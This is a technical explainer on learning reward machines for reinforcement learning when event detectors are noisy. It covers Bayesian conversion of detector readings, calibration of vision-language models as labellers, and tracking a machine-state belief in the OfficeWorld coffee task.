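# Inferring reward machines from the probabilities that event detectors report

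## Reward machines and the detectors they depend on

A reward machine is a finite automaton that describes what earns a reinforcement-learning agent its reward. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Standard algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and the latest action. Many tasks violate that assumption because the value of an action depends on what the agent did earlier. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to deal with such tasks. The machine changes state in response to events such as "coffee collected" and gives out reward as it does so. Its state records how far the task has progressed.

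In a simulator, the programmer can supply a reward machine's events exactly, but a robot has to detect them with cameras, range sensors and classifiers, which miss some events and report others that never happened. Most methods for inferring a reward machine from experience assume perfect detection. When detection is imperfect, a learner can round each detector's confidence to yes or no and use the same methods, or it can reason with the probabilities directly.

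### The coffee task

The usual test bed is OfficeWorld, a grid of 9 by 12 cells. The experiments in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) use a version with two coffee machines, an office, a mail pick-up point and six decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward depends on more than the agent's position, since the same step into the office earns 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 otherwise.

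A proposition is a true-or-false statement about one step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The set of propositions true at a step is that step's label, and a labelling function maps what the agent observes to labels. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode. Each trace has one of three outcomes: the agent reached the goal, failed permanently (a dead end), or had not finished when the trace stopped.

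*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, P, δ, r, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩. U is a finite set of states and P is the set of propositions. The transition function δ: U × 2^P → U takes the current state and a label (a subset of P) and returns the next state. The reward function r: U × U → ℝ assigns a number to each move between states. The machine starts in u₀. It ends in the accepting state u_A if the agent completes the task and in the rejecting state u_R if the agent can no longer complete it.

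Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the smallest automaton for the Coffee task. With the task's rewards attached, it has these transitions:

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no office | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and office together | u_A | 1 |
| u₀ | decoration, no coffee | u_R | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | office | u_A | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration, no office | u_R | 0 |
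| any | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The second row covers grids where coffee and office share a cell. The "no coffee" and "no office" conditions on the decoration rows keep the machine deterministic by ensuring that no label satisfies two rows.

Suppose the agent starts one cell to the right of a coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office. The trace is ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. The reward machine passes through u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁ and u_A, and gives its single reward on the last move. Once the agent bases its decisions on both its position and the machine state, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

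### Inferring the machine when the labels are right

Either a person must write the reward machine or the agent must infer it. Inferring it can help a lot. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car that had to obey right-of-way rules. Their agent inferred the machine during training and reached optimal behaviour within 100,000 training steps, while the two baselines still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

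Inference starts from traces with known outcomes. A machine is valid for a trace if it ends in u_A on a goal trace, in u_R on a dead-end trace, and in neither on an unfinished one. Many machines are valid for any finite set of traces, including useless ones that memorise each episode, so the learner looks for the machine with the fewest states. Xu and colleagues describe this preference as a form of Occam's razor, and their proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy depends on it. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard, because deciding whether a valid machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete.

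The learner starts without a complete set of traces. It keeps a current hypothesis, lets the agent act on it, and revises it when an episode contradicts it. Suppose the trace above is the agent's first success. A machine whose only working state is u₀ can explain it by moving to u_A on "office". Later the agent enters the office without coffee and the episode continues, although the machine is already in u_A. That unfinished trace is a counterexample. The learner can repair the machine by moving to u_A on "coffee" instead, but the next time the agent picks up coffee, the episode continues again. No machine with one working state is valid for all three traces, so the learner adds a second, u₁.

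Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this loop makes only finitely many revisions if the set of candidate machines is finite and contains the true one. Each new hypothesis fits every earlier counterexample, so the loop never proposes a rejected machine again.

Methods differ mainly in how they search:

- Constraint solving, the approach of Xu and colleagues, writes "a machine with k states fits these traces" as a logical formula, hands it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, and raises k until a solution exists.
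- Logic programming, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use, expresses traces and machine as rules and has an inductive learner called ILASP find the smallest set of transition rules that covers the traces.
- Local search starts from a random machine and changes one transition at a time, as in the work of Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*.
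- State merging begins with a large tree that has a branch for every trace and merges states for as long as the result still fits; Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude with a method of this family.

Even with perfect labels, a learner can infer the wrong reward machine. If a grid's layout forces the agent past the coffee machine on every route to the office, the traces contain no evidence that coffee matters, and the smallest valid machine leaves it out. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues address this by learning from 50 random grids at once. The smallest machine can also be wrong when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a task in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The smallest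 machine that predicts the reward correctly does not track where the cookie might be, so they search instead for a machine that predicts which labels can come next.

All four lines of work take the labelling function as given. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that this requires a user to write one for every environment and task, and they replace it with formulas over the raw observations. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers the labelling function together with the machine.

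### What one wrong label does

The guarantee of finitely many revisions rests on the true machine being valid for every trace. One detection error is enough to break that.

If the agent collects coffee but the detector misses it, the learner stores ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ as a goal trace when the agent reaches the office. In another episode, the agent takes an equally long route to the office without coffee, and the learner stores the same sequence as unfinished. A deterministic machine always ends in the same state on the same sequence, so no machine of any size is valid for both traces. When a search has no solution, the procedure of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues adds a state and tries again, which in this case would continue until the time limit. Such conflicts are more likely when learners compress traces, commonly by deleting empty labels and immediate repeats, because both episodes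 then become ⟨{office}⟩ however long the routes were.

A false detection can lead the learner to a wrong machine that still fits everything it has seen. Suppose the agent is carrying coffee along a corridor when the office detector fires by mistake. The episode continues, so the learner records ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ as unfinished. Suppose also that every successful delivery so far happened to pass the mail, giving ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩, and that the record already shows that the office alone, mail followed by office, and coffee followed by mail all fall short of the goal. The smallest valid machine then needs three working states, where the true one has two, and the obvious candidate requires coffee, then mail, then office. When the agent next delivers coffee without passing the mail, and the detectors make no errors, ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ reaches the goal, which contradicts the earlier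 record.

Even rare errors of this kind can matter. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues cap OfficeWorld episodes at 250 steps. If a detector fired falsely on 1 per cent of steps and its errors were independent, about 92 per cent of episodes of that length would contain at least one false event.

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe a case in which the errors depend on location. The workspace has two rows of five cells, and the agent's map wrongly shows an obstacle at the coffee machine and a second office in the cell above the real one. The agent fetches coffee, walks through the cell with the imaginary office into the real one, and earns a reward of 1. The true machine, given the labels from this map, enters its failure state at the coffee machine and predicts 0 throughout. Verginis and colleagues point out that no other machine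 would do better, because the labels no longer separate rewarded trajectories from unrewarded ones. For example, an agent that waited one step in the imaginary office would produce the same label sequence as one that went on to the real office. More episodes do not help while the map stays wrong, because each visit to a mislabeled cell produces the same wrong label.

### The problem with soft labels

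Parac and colleagues replace the labelling function with one that returns a probability for each proposition, which they compute from the raw detector output using Bayes' rule. These probabilities form a soft label, such as {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.01}, and a soft trace is the sequence of soft labels from one episode. They assume that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own detector, and that the learner knows the outcome of each episode with certainty. The second assumption is reasonable when a person supervises the agent and can tell whether it has finished the task, but less so when that judgement comes from the same unreliable sensors.

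The learner has a set of episodes, each consisting of a soft trace and an outcome known with certainty. Each soft trace corresponds to one hard trace, the sequence of labels that actually occurred, which the learner never sees. The learner must find the smallest machine that is valid for these hidden traces. With three propositions and five steps, a single soft trace might stand for any of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, hard traces, though most of them are very improbable.

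The outcomes are the only firm evidence, and a learner can use them to correct the detectors' errors. Suppose the coffee detector reports a probability of 0.4, the office detector reports 0.98 a few steps later, and the episode ends in success. Thresholding at 0.5 removes the coffee from the trace, which then contradicts the true machine. A learner that keeps the 0.4 can treat the success as evidence that the coffee was there. Verginis and colleagues use part of each approach. Their agent maintains probabilities for every cell and updates them as it explores, but it passes to the inference step only the propositions at 0.5 or above, without their probabilities. Their convergence proof therefore requires that the estimated labels eventually become more likely right than wrong.

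In one related problem, the labels are exact but the rewards are random. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a mining task in which the agent sells ore at a fluctuating price, so identical label sequences earn different amounts. An ordinary learner then finds either no consistent machine or an enormous one that fits the noise. Wrong labels cause the same failures, but the paper's method does not fix them. It attaches a distribution of rewards to each transition and accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within a known bound of the expected one. This tolerates small variations in price, but it does not help when a detector misses an event, such as the agent picking up coffee, and the machine follows the wrong path.

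In the other, the machine's own transitions are random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines a probabilistic reward machine by a function τ(q′ | q, σ), the probability of moving to state q′ on reading label σ in state q. Such a machine could model a task in which a coffee machine sometimes dispenses an empty cup. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers these machines, using a probabilistic version of the coffee-and-office task as its example. This randomness is part of the task and would remain even with flawless detectors, whereas label noise comes from the detectors and can be reduced with a better camera.

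### Learning a machine and tracking a known one

Much of the evidence on noisy labels concerns an easier task than inferring the machine. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume the machine is known and estimate only its current state. In one of their examples, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, it puts the probability of gold at 0.6. If the robot treats any event with a probability above 0.5 as having happened and digs there, it concludes that it has gold. Each state estimate builds on the last, so the error carries forward to every later step.

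In tracking, that damage ends with the episode, because the next one starts again from u₀, but in learning, the mislabelled trace stays in the data and constrains every machine the learner considers afterwards. Tracking also requires a known transition function δ, which a learner doesn't have. A method that tracks well under noise may therefore be no help in learning δ.

A learner has to do both tasks, because it must run each hypothesized machine on uncertain labels to check whether it still fits. Parac and colleagues make this check with a belief over machine states, and their method infers a new machine when the current one probably does not account for the latest soft trace.

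## How a detector reading becomes a probability

### Detectors that answer yes or no

The simplest detector gives a yes or a no at each step. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, describe it with two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the detector fires when the event is present. Specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. The learner needs something else, namely the probability that the event happened given that the detector fired. That also depends on the prior, which is the probability of the event before any reading comes in. Bayes' rule combines the three:

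P(event | fired) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

If the detector stays silent, 1 − sensitivity replaces sensitivity in the formula, and specificity replaces 1 − specificity.

Parac and colleagues work through the coffee task. Two of the grid's 108 cells have a coffee machine, so the prior is 2/108, or about 0.019. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99. The agent steps left and the coffee detector fires:

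0.99 × 2/108 / [0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108] ≈ 0.65

Had the detector stayed silent, the probability of coffee would have been about 0.0002.

When a coffee detector that is right 99 per cent of the time fires, there is still about one chance in three that the agent is not at a coffee machine. Suppose the agent spreads 10,800 steps evenly over the grid. It spends 200 of them at a coffee machine, and the detector fires on 198. The detector also fires on 1 per cent of the other 10,600 steps, which is 106, so only 198 of the 304 detections are correct. The office occupies a single cell, where the agent spends 100 steps, so when an equally accurate office detector fires, the probability that the agent is there is 0.48. A learner that thresholds at 0.5 would discard every office detection.

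The same rule is simpler when written in odds. A detection multiplies the prior odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 99 here. The prior odds of coffee are 1 to 53, so the odds after a detection are 99 to 53. For rare events, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would leave the coffee probability at 0.65, while raising specificity from 0.99 to 0.999 would increase it to 0.95.

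Parac and colleagues state the noise levels in their experiments as "sensor confidence", meaning the probability that an event occurred given that the detector reported it. They choose sensitivity and specificity to produce that probability. With the coffee prior above, a confidence of 0.8 requires a detector that errs on only about one reading in 200.

The effect also appears with real images. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, as the labelling function. In a grid world of coloured shapes, they asked the model Gemma-4-31B whether the agent was standing on a circle. It was right on 99.4 per cent of frames and found 98.7 per cent of the true cases. But 11.5 per cent of its detections were false, because the agent was on a circle in only 4.3 per cent of frames.

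A detection of a rare event is more likely to be correct when the learner knows when the event can happen. In a 3D room where the agent picks up objects, Parac and Ardon asked the model at which frame each object disappeared, then moved each answer to the nearest step, within four frames, at which the agent had tried to pick something up. Each proposition, such as "the agent has just picked up a red object", was true on only about 1 per cent of steps, but at least 98 per cent of the model's detections were correct for every proposition. Events are much more common among the steps where the agent tried to pick something up than among all steps.

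### Detectors that report a score

A yes-or-no detector can produce only two probabilities for each proposition, however clear the image is. Many detectors instead report a graded score, which can separate a clear view of a coffee machine from a doubtful one. A neural event classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, and maps it to a number between 0 and 1. An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever a text phrase describes and scores each candidate region by how well it matches the phrase. Such a score may rank the candidates well, but regions scoring 0.4 do not necessarily contain the object 40 per cent of the time.

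With a vision-language model, the usual method is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the logits of the two possible answers. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, does this to judge from ten video frames whether a robot has carried out an instruction. If z₁ and z₀ are the logits for "true" and "false", the probability of success is

p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

The biases b₁ and b₀ shift the balance between the answers, and the temperature T makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The choice of logits also matters, because a model may use different tokens for "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) therefore distinguishes a readout that compares two tokens from one that compares eight.

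Asking the model to state its confidence in words is easier but can be much less informative. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models multiple-choice questions about 100 food photographs, clean and degraded. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Ferdous measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Under heavy motion blur, stated confidence scored 0.57 and the average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.96. The model made only about seven errors in that condition, so the figures are rough, but stated confidence also scored lower in most of the other conditions.

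### Measuring and repairing calibration

A detector is calibrated if, on the occasions when it reports probability p, the event occurs on a fraction p of them. To check this, researchers collect reports on examples where they know the truth and sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average report. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

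ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average report in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b and N is the total. Papers on vision-language models usually compute ECE for the model's confidence in its chosen answer, so "observed frequency" means accuracy. Learning a reward machine requires ECE for the reported probability of the event itself, where "observed frequency" means how often the event occurred.

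A low ECE can be misleading for rare events. Suppose a coffee detector reports 0.01 on 950 of 1,000 steps, and coffee is present on 1 per cent of those. On the other 50 steps it reports 0.9, and coffee is present on 30. The ECE is 0.05 × |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.015, which looks excellent, although two in five of the confident detections are false. A detector that reported 2/108 at every step could have an ECE of zero, if coffee were present on that fraction of steps, yet its reports would give no information about where the coffee is.

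*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) relies mainly on calibration plots because, unlike the single number, they show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. But they don't show everything. On the clean photographs, Ferdous found that the plots for stated confidence and token probability looked alike, because the model was almost always right and both signals were high.

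The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T. T is chosen to maximise the probability given to the known outcomes in a separate set of examples. Probabilities move towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from it if T is below 1. The order of the scores doesn't change, so temperature scaling cannot make a detector better at telling coffee from no coffee. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this for yes-or-no questions about text, where rescaling changed the calibration error but none of the answers. A detector that is biased towards "yes" also needs a bias term, because changing T alone leaves a report of 0.5 at 0.5.

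Isotonic regression can correct distortions that a single temperature cannot. It replaces each score with the event frequency observed near that score, but never gives a higher score a lower probability. If coffee was present on 5 per cent of the steps with scores near 0.3 and on 3 per cent of an equal number with scores near 0.5, the method merges the two groups and assigns 4 per cent to both. It needs enough examples at every score level, but high scores, which matter most to the learner, are scarce when the event is rare.

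Either repair can fail when conditions change. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clean images and applied it to degraded ones. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Accuracy in severe low light had dropped from 99 to 22 per cent while the model's confidence hardly changed, and the fitted temperature made the model even more confident in its wrong answers.

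### How well calibrated vision-language models are

Measured calibration errors are moderate on simple questions about whether an object is present. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used POPE, a benchmark of 9,000 questions of the form "Is there a bus in the image?". The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.040 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.067, 0.082 and 0.085 for the 3-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so the larger Qwen models were not better calibrated.

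A model can have a moderate ECE even if its confidence is useless. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.087 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images from the COCO collection. The model gave all 2,000 answers a confidence of at least 0.9 and got 91.1 per cent right, so the ECE is essentially its error rate. On the harder questions of the VQAv2 benchmark, its average confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6 per cent. Temperature scaling may not help with scores that extreme. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues, based on text models, that once nearly all the probability is on one token, the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise.

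Models can also be confident about objects missing from their input. Some systems save time by discarding part of the image before the language model processes it. Tan and colleagues found that when this removed the queried object completely, accuracy fell from 59 to 17 per cent, while average confidence went from 0.80 to 0.82. A robot that speeds up its detector this way could miss the coffee machine and still confidently report a low probability of coffee.

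False positives are a particular concern for rare events, and several results point to a bias towards "yes". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about common ground in a map-based dialogue. When the model saw one or both maps, its expected calibration error was below 0.1 on questions whose true answer was yes and between 0.40 and 0.52 on those whose true answer was no. Splitting by the true answer exaggerates such gaps, because even a calibrated model looks overconfident on the cases where its likelier answer was wrong. But the overall error, about 0.17 to 0.19, does not show where the errors lie.

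The evidence closest to reward machine events comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested how well 13 models could judge whether recorded robot manipulation attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.77. If a coffee detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.77 each, a detection would raise the probability of coffee from 2 per cent to only about 6 per cent. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved. When it depended on physical contact, as in assembly, none exceeded 0.60, and in ambiguous cases they tended to answer "success". "Coffee collected" depends partly on contact, since the gripper has to be holding the cup.

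Specialised training made Chen's model better calibrated on new recordings from a type of robot it had trained on, with an ECE of 0.032 compared with 0.114 for the model it started from. On 459 episodes from labs and robots that were new to it, its ECE was 0.148, and Chen warns against taking those probabilities at face value. A robot team would therefore need some examples with known outcomes from its own workspace to check the calibration.

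Training a model to report better confidence also has limits. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes one such method and found that most of the confident errors in its sample came from the model perceiving things that were not there. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested that method and found that it lowered ECE without tying the model's confidence more closely to what it had seen or how it had reasoned.

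### Posteriors, likelihoods and changing frequencies

The answer is yes for half of POPE's questions, whereas an agent wandering OfficeWorld meets coffee on about 2 per cent of steps. A model calibrated on POPE would therefore be badly calibrated in OfficeWorld, even if it recognised coffee machines as well as it recognises the objects in POPE.

A classifier outputs a posterior, P(event | reading), which depends on the event's frequency in the training data. A likelihood is P(reading | event), the probability of getting this reading if the event is present. Sensitivity is a likelihood, and so is 1 − specificity, the probability of a detection if the event is absent. Making coffee rarer changes the posterior but neither of these likelihoods.

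To recover the likelihood from a classifier, the learner divides its output by the training prior. If the classifier reports p and the event made up a fraction π of its training data, Bayes' rule gives

P(reading | event) = P(reading) × p/π

P(reading | no event) = P(reading) × (1 − p)/(1 − π)

P(reading) is hard to compute for an image, but it is the same in both lines and cancels when they are compared. The learner can then apply the frequency π′ that holds in use:

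p′ = π′ × p/π / [π′ × p/π + (1 − π′) × (1 − p)/(1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples with and without coffee reports 0.9 for coffee. That reading is nine times as likely with coffee as without. With the OfficeWorld prior of 2/108, the odds of coffee become 9 to 53, a probability of about 0.15. This conversion adds a constant to the logit, which the biases in Chen's formula can do but a temperature cannot.

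One conversion at the start is not enough, because an agent that learns changes how often it meets each event. At first it wanders, and its steps are spread roughly evenly over the grid. Later it might deliver coffee in 12 steps, passing the coffee machine and the office once each, and step on a decoration only once in 1,000 steps. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 0.99, a detection comes to mean something different:

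| Event | Share of steps, wandering | Probability after a detection | Share of steps, trained | Probability after a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2/108 | 0.65 | 1/12 | 0.90 |
| Office | 1/108 | 0.48 | 1/12 | 0.90 |
| Decoration | 6/108 | 0.85 | 1/1,000 | 0.09 |

A learner that keeps the old priors assigns too little probability to coffee and the office, and far too much to the agent having broken something. Parac and colleagues set their priors from how often each proposition occurs in the environment and do not update the sensor model during training. In another experiment, their detectors are linear classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes of random behaviour, so the outputs reflect how often events occur under a random agent. They do not measure how much this harms learning.

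The learner can estimate the new frequency from how often the detector fires. If it fires on a fraction a of steps, then

π′ = (a − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 and fires on 9.2 per cent of steps, the estimated rate of the event is (0.092 − 0.01)/0.98, or about 1/12. The estimate is poor for very rare events, because most detections are then false and a small error in the assumed specificity can shift the estimate by more than the event's true rate.

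Adjusting the prior assumes that only the frequencies change, and that a coffee machine produces the same readings as before. If the trained agent approaches the machine from a new angle or in worse light, the likelihoods change too, and adjusting the prior won't fix the probabilities.

Parac and Ardon avoid part of the problem by measuring the vision-language model's true- and false-positive rates on trajectories with known labels and supplying the prior separately, so they can change the prior without altering the detector. A learner that applies the prior separately must take likelihoods as input. The 0.65 from the coffee example already includes the prior of 2/108, and applying that prior again would cut it to about 0.03.

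### From single propositions to a whole label

A reward machine reads a complete label, so the learner needs the probability that exactly this set of propositions is true. Parac and colleagues, who tie each proposition to its own detector, also treat the propositions as independent of one another once the readings are known. Li and colleagues and Verginis and colleagues make similar assumptions. If p_l is the probability of proposition l, the probability of a label L is a product:

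P(L) = ∏_{l ∈ L} p_l × ∏_{l ∉ L} (1 − p_l)

For the soft label {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.0001}, the label {coffee} has probability 0.65 × 0.9999, or about 0.65, and the empty label has probability about 0.35. The label {coffee, office} gets 0.000065. If coffee and office never share a cell, the true probability of {coffee, office} is zero, but the error is too small to matter. It would matter if both detectors reported probabilities close to 0.5. If both reported exactly 0.5, for example, {coffee, office} would get 0.25, and that label takes the Coffee machine straight from u₀ to u_A.

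Parac and Ardon give a case where the assumption fails badly. Their grid has 64 cells and six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so "red" can never be true on its own. The vision-language model has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for each proposition, and it reports red and no shape.

Taken alone, "red" has a prior of 2/64, and the detection raises it to 0.37. The product formula then puts nearly all of that 0.37 on the label {red}, which cannot occur. Parac and Ardon instead assign a prior to each whole label: 58/64 for an empty cell, 1/64 for each of the six objects and zero for everything else. If the agent is on a red object, the model must have missed the object's shape, which happens one time in ten. A false alarm on an empty cell is therefore more likely, and the probability of red falls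 to 0.06.

When the model reports both red and circle, the two readings support each other. With the prior over whole labels, the probability that the agent is on a red object is 0.84. Under the independence assumption, the probability of "red" stays at 0.37 whatever the shape detector reports, and the label {red, circle} gets only about 0.17. The product formula therefore overestimates the probability of an event reported in isolation and underestimates it when the two reports are consistent.

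However, someone has to specify the prior over the 2^|P| labels, most of which are usually impossible. In the grid, seven of the 32 labels can occur. Parac and Ardon had a language model write these priors from a description of the environment, and they matched an expert's priors in 119 of 120 runs.

The method still assumes that the detectors err independently, given the true label. But poor light can affect the colour and shape readings in the same step, and a model that falsely detects a red circle gets both wrong at once. The prior over labels does little to correct that error, because the agent could really have found a red circle. Repeated readings from the same place break a similar assumption across time steps.

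## Tracking the machine's state as a belief

A reward machine that reads hard labels is always in exactly one state. With soft labels, the learner can instead keep a probability for each state the machine might be in. Together, these probabilities are called the machine-state belief. Parac and colleagues give the agent this belief as input, along with its observations.

### The update

Before the first label arrives, all the belief is on u₀. At each step, the learner takes every state the machine might be in and every label that might be true. It looks up where that label would send the machine from that state, and adds the probability of the combination to the state it leads to. If b_t(u) is the belief in state u after t labels, then

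b_t(u′) = Σ_u Σ_L b_{t−1}(u) × P_t(L) × 1[δ(u, L) = u′]

Here P_t(L) is the probability of label L at step t, the product over propositions given earlier. The last factor is 1 if L takes the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can do the sum over labels first, because it does not depend on the belief. For each pair of states, it adds up the probabilities of the labels that lead from one to the other:

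T_t(u, u′) = Σ_{L : δ(u, L) = u′} P_t(L)

These numbers form a matrix T_t with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. If the belief is a row vector, the update is b_t = b_{t−1} T_t, and the belief after a whole episode is the starting vector multiplied by each step's matrix in order.

For the Coffee task, let c, o and d be the probabilities of coffee, office and decoration at one step. In the version of the Coffee machine that Parac and colleagues use, a decoration always leads to u_R, even if coffee or the office is in the same cell. Its transitions give this matrix:

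| From | To u₀ | To u₁ | To u_A | To u_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | (1 − c)(1 − d) | c(1 − o)(1 − d) | co(1 − d) | d |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | 0 | (1 − o)(1 − d) | o(1 − d) | d |
| u_A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u_R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1, so the total belief stays the same. OfficeWorld has eight propositions and therefore 256 possible labels, but the five propositions that this machine ignores drop out of the sums.

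Parac and colleagues work through two steps. The agent starts beside the coffee machine and neither detector fires, which gives the soft label {coffee: 0.0002, office: 0.0001}. It then steps left and the coffee detector fires, giving {coffee: 0.6513, office: 0.0001}. They leave decorations out of the example, so d is 0. After the first label, the belief is 0.9998 on u₀ and 0.0002 on u₁. The second label gives

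- u₀: 0.9998 × 0.3487 = 0.3486
- u₁: 0.9998 × 0.6512 + 0.0002 × 0.9999 = 0.6513
- u_A: about 0.0001

The belief leaves a 35 per cent chance that the detection was false and the agent has no coffee, whereas thresholding at 0.5 would have put the machine in u₁ with certainty.

### Rewards computed from a belief

An agent that does not know the machine's state cannot know what reward the machine would have given. Parac and colleagues use the expected reward, which weights the reward for each possible move by that move's probability:

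r̄_t = Σ_u Σ_L b_{t−1}(u) × P_t(L) × r(u, δ(u, L))

In the experiments, the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching a dead end. The formula then reduces to the increase in the belief in u_A minus the increase in the belief in u_R.

Suppose the agent in the example walks on to the office and the office detector fires. With the priors for a wandering agent, the office probability is 0.48, so the belief in u_A rises to about 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31. The agent therefore receives 0.31, less than a third of the full reward, even though both detectors were right and it completed the task. With the priors for a trained agent, each detected event has a probability of 0.90, so the agent would receive 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

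A single reward at the end of a long task also gives the agent little to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for progress. Parac and colleagues assign each state a potential, Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A), where |U| is the number of states and d is the smallest number of transitions from u to the goal. The potential of a belief is the average of the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities, Φ(b) = Σ_u b(u)Φ(u), and the extra reward at each step is γΦ(b_t) − Φ(b_{t−1}). The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shaping rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal.

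If the Coffee machine had no shortcut for coffee and office in the same cell, u₀ would have a potential of 2 and u₁ a potential of 3. With γ = 0.99, moving from certainty in u₀ to the example's belief of 0.35 in u₀ and 0.65 in u₁ would earn a bonus of 0.99 × 2.65 − 2, or about 0.62. With the shortcut, both states are one transition from the goal and have the same potential, so picking up coffee earns no bonus.

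The goal is infinitely far from the rejecting state, so Parac and colleagues use a large finite distance in practice. If that distance were 100, shifting 1 per cent of the belief from u₁ to u_R would reduce the agent's reward by about 1, as much as it gets for reaching the goal. Shaping made their agent learn faster on the Coffee task, but an agent without shaping eventually reached a similar return.

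### Counting the same reading twice

In an example by Parac and colleagues, the agent on the coffee machine keeps pushing left against a wall and stays where it is. It receives the same soft label at each step. The belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new.

After k such steps the belief is about 1 − 0.35^k. This is incorrect because all k steps concern the same cell, which either has a coffee machine or does not. It would be correct for k unrelated cells, each with a 65 per cent chance of containing a coffee machine.

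The correct belief depends on why the detector errs. If a printer in that cell looks like a coffee machine, the detector will make the same mistake every time, and the belief should stay at 0.65. If each error is independent, a second detection multiplies the odds by 99 again and should raise the belief to 0.995. The update gives 0.88, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

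The update also handles conflicting readings badly. If the detector fires once and then stays silent while the agent stands still, and its errors are independent, the two readings should cancel out and the probability of coffee should fall back to about 0.02. The update leaves it at 0.65 because the Coffee machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀, so the belief in u₀ can never rise.

Small errors therefore add up over a long episode. Suppose an agent spends 250 steps away from any coffee machine, and its detector has an independent 1 per cent chance of firing falsely at each step. Each false detection removes 65 per cent of the remaining belief in u₀. By the end, the agent's belief that it has coffee averages about 0.81.

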